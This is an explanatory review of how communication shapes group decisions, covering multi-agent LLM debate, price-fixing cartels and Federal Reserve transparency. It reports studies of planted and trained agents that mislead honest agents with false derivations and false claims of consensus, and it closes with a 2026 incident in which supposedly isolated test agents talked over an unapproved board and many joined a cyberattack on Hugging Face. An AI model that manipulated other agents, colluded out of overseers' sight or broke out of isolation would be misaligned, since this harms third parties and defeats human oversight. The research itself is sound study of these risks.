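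Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after agents debated than after they reflected alone. In longer debates, the three agents' answers became so closely linked that together they carried little more information than one independent opinion. A unanimous answer is therefore weaker evidence of correctness when the agents have debated than when they answered separately.

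### Debating to win or to agree

Incentives may explain some of these failures. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* models two debaters and a judge. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned answer and cares only about the verdict. In the babbling equilibrium, the judge learns nothing from them. In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters want to agree, so they may drop a disagreement that would have changed the judge's mind.

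The researchers then had six pairs of models look for mistakes in answers written by other models. The two models in a pair often erred on different questions. If a judge could always tell which of them was right, the pair would make 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than its better member alone.

Actual debate achieved little of this. In four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model alone, on a 100-point scale that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. Consensus-seeking pairs scored close to the average of their two members, because the stronger model often deferred to the weaker one. Only a collaborative protocol, in which debaters are asked to supply missing evidence, beat the stronger model on average.

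The theory supports collaboration less firmly than the experiment does. Its ranking of the three kinds of debate compares the worst equilibrium under competition with the best equilibria under the other two. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to be informative, but the difficulty is getting them to be informative. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, so finding one doesn't show that competitors will babble. The paper cites experiments in which competitive debate did inform the judge. The collaborative protocol checks quotations word for word and has debaters audit their own claims, so cooperation may not be the only reason it did better in the experiment.

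### One member with a hidden aim

These failures occurred in groups without a saboteur. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) added an insider to a group of three honest agents answering multiple-choice questions. The insider argued for an assigned wrong option over three rounds. Only the honest agents' answers counted, so the insider had to persuade them.

The honest agents were right 68.9 per cent of the time without an insider and 61.0 per cent with an untrained one. The researchers then built a simulation of how honest agents respond to messages and trained the insider against it. During a debate, the trained insider drafted several messages and sent the one the simulation predicted would work best. Accuracy fell to 25.4 per cent. The insider had learned to present false derivations and claim that the group already agreed. A model that read the transcripts identified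 the insider in only 13 per cent of debates.

One of the three honest agents had a prompt that made it suggestible, and all three ran on a fairly small model, so other groups may resist better. Ju and colleagues also found a defence, which was to train the honest agents to prefer the answers they would have given without an insider. This restored accuracy under attack to 68.8 per cent. Without an attack, these agents scored 71.3 per cent, so the training hadn't made them worse at ordinary debate.

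In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams ranked items by their usefulness for survival. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking of the items and told it to sabotage the result, but it did little damage. They suggest that the teams diluted the saboteur's influence just as they diluted expert advice. A team can compromise between rankings more easily than between the options of a multiple-choice question.

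### Adding more advocates

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of the agents were planted to argue for a false answer. When there were three, they argued for the same answer but had no joint plan. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent for its answer in a separate call that the others couldn't see.

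When nobody advocated the false answer, 0.6 per cent of honest agents privately gave it by the end of the debate. This rose to 44.8 per cent with one advocate and 60.5 per cent with three. Other honest agents provided little protection. An honest agent alone with one advocate ended up with the false answer 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent for honest agents in a group of ten on the same questions, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

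With three advocates, an honest agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9 per cent when no other honest agent had switched and 66 per cent when at least five had. Huang and colleagues conclude that honest agents pass the error on. But agents may also be easier to mislead on some questions than on others, and many would then switch on those questions even if they didn't influence one another.

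Planted agents can also coordinate on what to say. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompts of one, two or three agents in a group of five. The planted agents either all argued for the same assigned wrong answer or each chose a wrong answer separately. After one round of debate, another model read the responses and decided the final answer. The table shows how often the attack made the group wrong on questions it otherwise got right.

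| Planted agents | Same wrong answer | Separate wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| Two | 16.98% | 11.32% |
| Three | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Three planted agents would have won every majority vote by giving the same answer, but the deciding model could also weigh the evidence. They did much more damage with a shared target than without one, which is consistent with coordination helping. The benefit is uncertain, though, because a gap also appears in the first row, where the planted agent has nobody to coordinate with, and because the percentages in the last row correspond to about 15 and 6 questions out of 53. In a third version, the planted agents told different agents different things, like the traitors in the Byzantine agreement problem, and this changed only 5.66 per cent of the answers.

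At most 3.26 per cent of honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the damage seems to have come from misleading the deciding model. That share is far lower than in Huang and colleagues' discussions, but Liu's agents had one round of debate instead of sixteen and could look up documents. These results come from GPT-4o, and the choice of model also matters. When all the agents and the deciding model ran on GPT-5, three planted agents with a shared target changed 6.90 per cent of the answers. With GPT-6 Astra, they changed only 3.28 per cent.

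Coordination may help planted agents more when they can prepare their material together. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote, arranged and checked social-media posts that used true statements to suggest a false rumour. For one news event, readers accepted the rumour 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt. The three agents also revised their drafts, which could explain part of the difference, and the readers judged the posts separately instead of debating them.

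### Conformity, persuasion or strategy

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may be reasoning well, like the juror who trusts her two colleagues' guilty signals over her own innocent one. If it gives the majority's answer in public but keeps its own in private, it is only conforming, or it could be agreeing strategically if it gains something by hiding its view.

In Huang and colleagues' discussions, the change was mostly private. With three advocates, honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent, more often ignoring the claim or hedging. When the researchers asked agents for their own view, the final share of false answers fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent, so the private answers weren't just summaries of the discussion. Agents whose private answers were still correct rejected the false claim in only 61.9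 per cent of their turns.

Other experiments have found that public agreement can hide private dissent. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents debated questions whose answers depended on an intermediate fact. In three of four models, agents that gave in to the majority still represented their original intermediate fact internally.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when such silence prevents a group from correcting itself. Let $c$ be the probability that an agent states the majority's answer when it privately disagrees, and $a$ the probability that it then adopts that answer privately too. Let $\gamma$ measure how much more often agents who state their own view and face dissent correct a mistake than abandon a right answer. If almost everyone is wrong, the few who are right gain ground only when

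$$(1-c)\gamma > ca, \quad\text{or}\quad c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With $\gamma=0.6$ and $a=0.5$, the group can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 per cent of the time. Across nine models, discussion helped less as the rate of hidden disagreement rose further above this threshold. Agents hid disagreement less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced dissenting agents to state the majority's answer, discussion brought almost no benefit. Forcing them to state their own answer helped only one of four models, because the other three models' public answers already matched their private ones.

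Batra and colleagues' results suggest that agents often decide before they weigh the arguments in writing. The researchers interrupted agents that had just read the others' responses and made them answer immediately. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4 per cent already gave the new one when interrupted, compared with 22.3 per cent of those that changed their answer in solitary reflection. The figures were 52.4 and 35.4 per cent for Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 per cent for Gemma. But the others' reasoning influenced agents more than the answers alone did, so the agents weren't merely counting votes.

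There is less evidence that honest agents agree strategically. In an example from *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent publicly endorsed a bill to preserve "coalition unity" but rejected it off the record. That looks tactical, although the agent may have been writing what people in policy debates say. Mansuri and colleagues also found that reasoning models shared evidence for their own answer and kept contrary evidence private, as an advocate would, even though the group's goal was to find the right answer and the models had nothing to gain by this.

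Conformity and persuasion therefore explain the honest agents' behaviour better than strategic choice does. Ju's insider was strategic, because its training rewarded it for changing other agents' answers. Researchers could test more directly whether honest agents are strategic by changing what the agents score points for while keeping the messages they read the same. Strategic agents would change what they say, unlike agents that merely conform.

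### Testing the predictions about voting

None of these experiments tests the prediction that committee members share private information less honestly when the decision must be unanimous than when a majority is enough. A test would need to run agents with private evidence and different standards for accepting an answer under both voting rules.

Some experiments give agents private evidence but a shared aim, in which case the theory allows everyone to report honestly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* cites a test of 15 models in which groups with the facts divided among their members were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the facts. Language models can therefore fail to share information even when they have no incentive to withhold it.

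The prediction about a bloc of two in a jury of three is also untested, because none of the planted agents compared evidence and agreed to vote together. Batra's agents lost much of their independence, which in the jury example would make the group no more accurate than one juror. Their accuracy didn't fall, so correcting errors must have made up for the loss of independence.

### The missing test of a private channel

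In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied committees in which hidden colluders shared a private channel, but their aim was to test monitors that read the models' internal activity. No published debate experiment appears to compare a private channel between some debaters with an open channel.

Such an experiment could use groups of five in which two planted agents must get the group to accept a wrong answer. The planted agents should see the question before they choose that answer. If their prompts named it, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, they would have less to settle in private. The experimenter would then compare four conditions with the same instruction to coordinate:

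| Extra channel for the planted agents | Who can read it | Whether the others know it exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Open | Everyone | Yes |
| Disclosed private | Only the planted agents | Yes |
| Secret private | Only the planted agents | No |

The last three conditions should allow the same number of extra messages, so that any difference between them comes from who can read the channel or who knows about it. Repeating all four conditions without the instruction would separate the instruction's effect from the channel's. The experimenter should record private answers after every round and decide each debate both by majority vote and by a judge.

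In theory, the private channels should help the planted agents more than the open channel does. The secret channel should help most, as with the two engineers who met before reporting to the council.

The experiment would need more questions than Liu and colleagues used. With separate questions for each condition, it would need about 85 per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 28 and 11 per cent, and about 450 per condition if the rates were 28 and 20 per cent.

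## Records of cartels, committees and AI agents at work

Companies that fix prices, unlike students in a laboratory, can risk millions and meet for years, and they choose who talks to whom. Records of such groups are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody randomly assigned which groups could talk, but they show how people behave when much more is at stake.

### Sugar refiners and their sales figures

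The Sugar Institute was the trade association of US cane sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) is based largely on the notes of Louis Place, a vice president of one member firm. He wrote them for about six colleagues, so they are fairly candid, though he had strong opinions about how the institute should work.

The institute's rules required refiners to announce their prices publicly and give no secret discounts, which made price cuts easier to detect. The institute never fixed prices or set quotas. Within a year, the refiners' profit margin (price minus marginal cost, divided by price) had doubled.

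To catch secret discounts, the institute also collected figures from its members, and its staff usually gave out only the totals. A refiner could then see whether its market share was falling without learning how much any one rival had sold. Members readily shared production and delivery figures, but many objected to sharing sales figures. The largest refiner, with about a quarter of the market, refused from the start, and others followed.

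The institute then gave the sales totals only to refiners that reported their own sales. This worked for a while, but each time a firm dropped out, the totals became a worse guide to the market and revealed more about the remaining firms. If only two firms report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. By May 1930 only four refiners, all in the South, were still reporting, and the institute gave up.

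Refiners seem to have withheld figures more often than they falsified them. Genesove and Mullin found no sign of false statistics except in reports on undelivered contracts. Some executives may have disliked lying, but brokers, customers and purchases of raw sugar could also have exposed a false report, so the figures were not entirely cheap talk.

The refiners also investigated suspected cheating before they punished it. In March 1929 an executive of C&H, a West Coast refiner, suspected that eastern refiners had gained sales by not enforcing a thirty-day limit on contracts. He said he would check C&H's sales around the country and cut its price if its share was too small. The institute's secretary replied that if everyone shared their sales figures, nobody could have an "imaginary grievance". In another case, an investigator found that a grocery company had ties to warehouses. The refiner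 that supplied the company objected, and the institute's enforcement committee agreed to have an outside firm investigate again.

In the simplest models of repeated games, a breach or a bad month immediately starts a price war, and that threat alone stops firms from cheating. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), a later article by the same two economists, reports that members of the institute did cheat, but that the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Talk helped them distinguish cheating from misunderstandings, which the simplest models leave out.

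The refiners' experience partly supports the theory that firms can police an agreement by announcing their sales. Members wanted sales figures for that purpose, but margins rose even though the exchange failed. Place's notes cover only January 1929 to July 1930 and wouldn't include any deals refiners made outside the meetings he knew about. The law also limited what members discussed, because the institute's lawyer wouldn't let them negotiate output quotas.

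### Lysine producers who reported to a rival

The five major producers of lysine, an amino acid added to animal feed, ran a global cartel until mid-1995 and negotiated quotas among themselves. The European Commission (2000) later fined them a total of almost 110 million euros. Buyers usually negotiated prices privately with each seller, so the producers couldn't see what their rivals charged or sold.

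The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) describes the talks meeting by meeting. In June 1992 the American company ADM, whose new plant had roughly doubled the world's capacity, met the Japanese producers Ajinomoto and Kyowa, and the three agreed to raise the North American price from $0.70 to $1.05 a pound by October. When all five producers met in Paris that October, Ajinomoto and its European subsidiary prepared a fake trade-association agenda to hide the meeting's purpose.

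Prices rose in Europe and the United States but not everywhere, and the producers accused one another of breaking the agreement. By the end of November, the other producers noted that ADM was offering very low prices. The producers blamed the return to low prices partly on their failure to agree how much each could sell. The table shows three of the plans they discussed, in tons a year.

| Producer | Ajinomoto and Kyowa's plan, July 1992 | Sewon's plan, August 1992 | Asian producers' target, June 1993 |
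|---|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 64,800 | 81,200 |
| ADM | 48,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 33,600 | 44,400 |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 26,600 | 32,900 |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 12,000 | 13,500 |

The two plans from 1992 both total 185,000 tons, but Sewon, a Korean producer, moved 12,100 tons from the Japanese companies to itself and Cheil, the other Korean producer. Like the couple choosing between the opera and the fight, the producers all wanted to agree but preferred different agreements. Levenstein and Suslow, who studied a sample of international cartels, point out that cartel members can use the same conversation to bargain and to watch for cheating.

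The four Asian producers also used a private meeting to bargain as a bloc. In June 1993, six days before all five producers were due to meet, they agreed to offer ADM 54,000 tons and settle for 60,000. At the full meeting, ADM insisted on 65,000, and they left the matter to the companies' presidents.

That May, ADM had proposed a way to enforce quotas. Each producer would report its sales to Ajinomoto, which would pass the results on to the others. ADM already sent monthly sales reports in the citric acid industry, where Swiss accountants checked them every year. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the system the lysine cartel used. An Ajinomoto manager collected the sales figures every month and put them in a spreadsheet for the quarterly meetings. A producer that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold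 less than theirs.

Unlike the earlier scheme of fines, this gave every producer a reason to under-report, because a higher sales figure could oblige it to buy from its rivals. Suppose everyone knows that the five firms together sold 100 tons, and each has a quota of 20. If one sells 25 and reports 20, the reports add up to only 95. The others know that someone lied, but not who, and the threat of a price war can deter such lies. If nobody knows the true total, a figure of 95 could mean that demand was weak. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that firms can still have good reason to report truthfully if demand doesn't vary too much.

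The lysine producers were not always truthful. Ajinomoto, which collected the reports, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures, though a company facing a fine has a reason to play down its cooperation with a cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz still judge the agreement largely successful. In the carbonless paper cartel, a later check against actual sales confirmed that the reports were accurate.

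Talking about prices alone seems not to have been enough for the lysine producers, but the timing doesn't prove that sales reports solved the problem. The reports were part of a system of quotas and compensation, and an FBI search at ADM had interrupted the earlier talks. At the June 1993 meeting, before agreeing on quotas, the five producers also noted that price increases in the United States and Europe had succeeded. Harrington and Skrzypacz present the figures from the July 1992 meeting as an agreed allocation, but according to the European Commission, the meeting ended without agreement.

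The producers could also punish a single firm without starting a general price war. In November 1992, ADM and Ajinomoto discussed having ADM sell lysine in Korea "so that Sewon will behave elsewhere". Ajinomoto had also threatened to file a legal complaint about Sewon's low prices in Europe unless Sewon cut its sales there, and Sewon agreed to a limit of 6,000 tons a year.

Other cartels may do better by sharing less. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, show that firms can sometimes sustain higher profits when they don't see one another's sales. Their conditions apply to cartels whose members each keep to a home market. A member that learned of strong demand in a rival's market might choose that moment to invade it. Ajinomoto and Sewon had wanted to divide the lysine market geographically, but ADM pushed for sales quotas instead.

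Most of what we know about these cartels comes from investigations, so the evidence leaves out cartels that nobody caught. Cartels that leave fewer records may be more likely to escape, which would make written reports look more common than they are. The lysine documents show firms cooperating for years with no known last round, but they don't show how much each producer valued future profits, so we can't use them to test the prediction that cooperation increases with the weight players give to the future.

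### When a committee's discussions became public

In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public would be able to read discussions they had thought were private. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to prepare minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. That October the committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later decided to publish new ones with a five-year delay.

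Greenspan had warned Congress that publication could reduce the discussions to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the discussions before and after the change and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, argue that publishing the committee's deliberations could have two opposite effects. Members who want to look competent to outsiders have more reason to prepare (the discipline effect). But those unsure of their own expertise also have more reason to agree with the others, to avoid being the only one who was wrong (the conformity effect). Members confident in their expertise might instead exaggerate their disagreement to stand out.

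Comparing the years before and after 1993 could confuse the effects of publication with those of changes in the economy, since members may disagree less when the right policy is clearer. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, who should have reacted less because their reputations were better established. If, for example, newer members' dissenting remarks fell from ten to six a meeting and experienced members' fell from ten to eight, the method would attribute only the extra fall of two to publication. If publication also made experienced members dissent less, the true effect would be larger.

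The researchers used software to measure how much members spoke, which topics they covered and how they expressed themselves.

| Part of the meeting | How newer members changed compared with experienced ones | Effect it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the economy, for which members prepare | More use of figures and a wider range of topics | Discipline |
| The choice of policy, which is more spontaneous | Fewer interjections, a narrower range of topics and less dissenting language | Conformity |

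To compare the discipline and conformity effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member influenced the topics colleagues talked about. Newer members became more influential after the change, especially over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. That is a reasonable claim about how much information newer members brought, but colleagues can take up a topic without making a better decision.

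Influence over the chair matters more than influence over other members. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the committee's decisions have followed the chair's preferred policy change almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. This may be partly because chairs propose what they expect the committee to accept.

The transcripts also leave out conversations before the meeting. Members who no longer wanted to disagree on the record may have done so privately beforehand, so the committee may have lost less dissent than the transcripts show. The transcripts cover only one committee under one chair, and other committees might react differently.

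These studies are more relevant to the theory of speakers with two audiences than to the theory of voting rules. A member who would have shared her doubts with colleagues may keep quiet when outsiders can also read what she says. The studies don't test the prediction that members share information less honestly when a decision must be unanimous, because the voting rule didn't change.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

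In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of the agents, or 58 per cent, joined the attack.

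Unlike the agents in the experiments with private channels, these agents communicated on a large scale even though their operator had intended to keep them apart. This weakens the case for relying on isolation to prevent collusion, because a designer first has to make sure the isolation works.

METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If OpenAI scored each agent separately, an agent could share what it learned about the scoring without losing anything. The agents would then have had little reason to mislead one another, just as A and B had little reason to mislead each other when they planned against C. That could explain why so many cooperated without a binding agreement. But this explanation depends on METR having read the agents' motives correctly, which is as uncertain as it was with the private plans in the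 experiments.

The incident is consistent with the prediction that a channel helps allies who need to coordinate, but we can't tell how much the board helped, because there was no similar group of agents without it to show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. About 500 agents used the board and did not join the attack, so using it was not enough to make an agent take part.

The incident also does not show whether agents with shared weights or prompts would still coordinate without a channel, since these agents had one. The 58 per cent is a poor guide to how often agents would join such an attack in other tests, because this case came to light after an attack on another company, and agents that coordinate without harming an outsider may go unnoticed. To find out what the board contributed, OpenAI would have to repeat the test in a secure copy of the environment, giving some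 groups a board and keeping others truly isolated.
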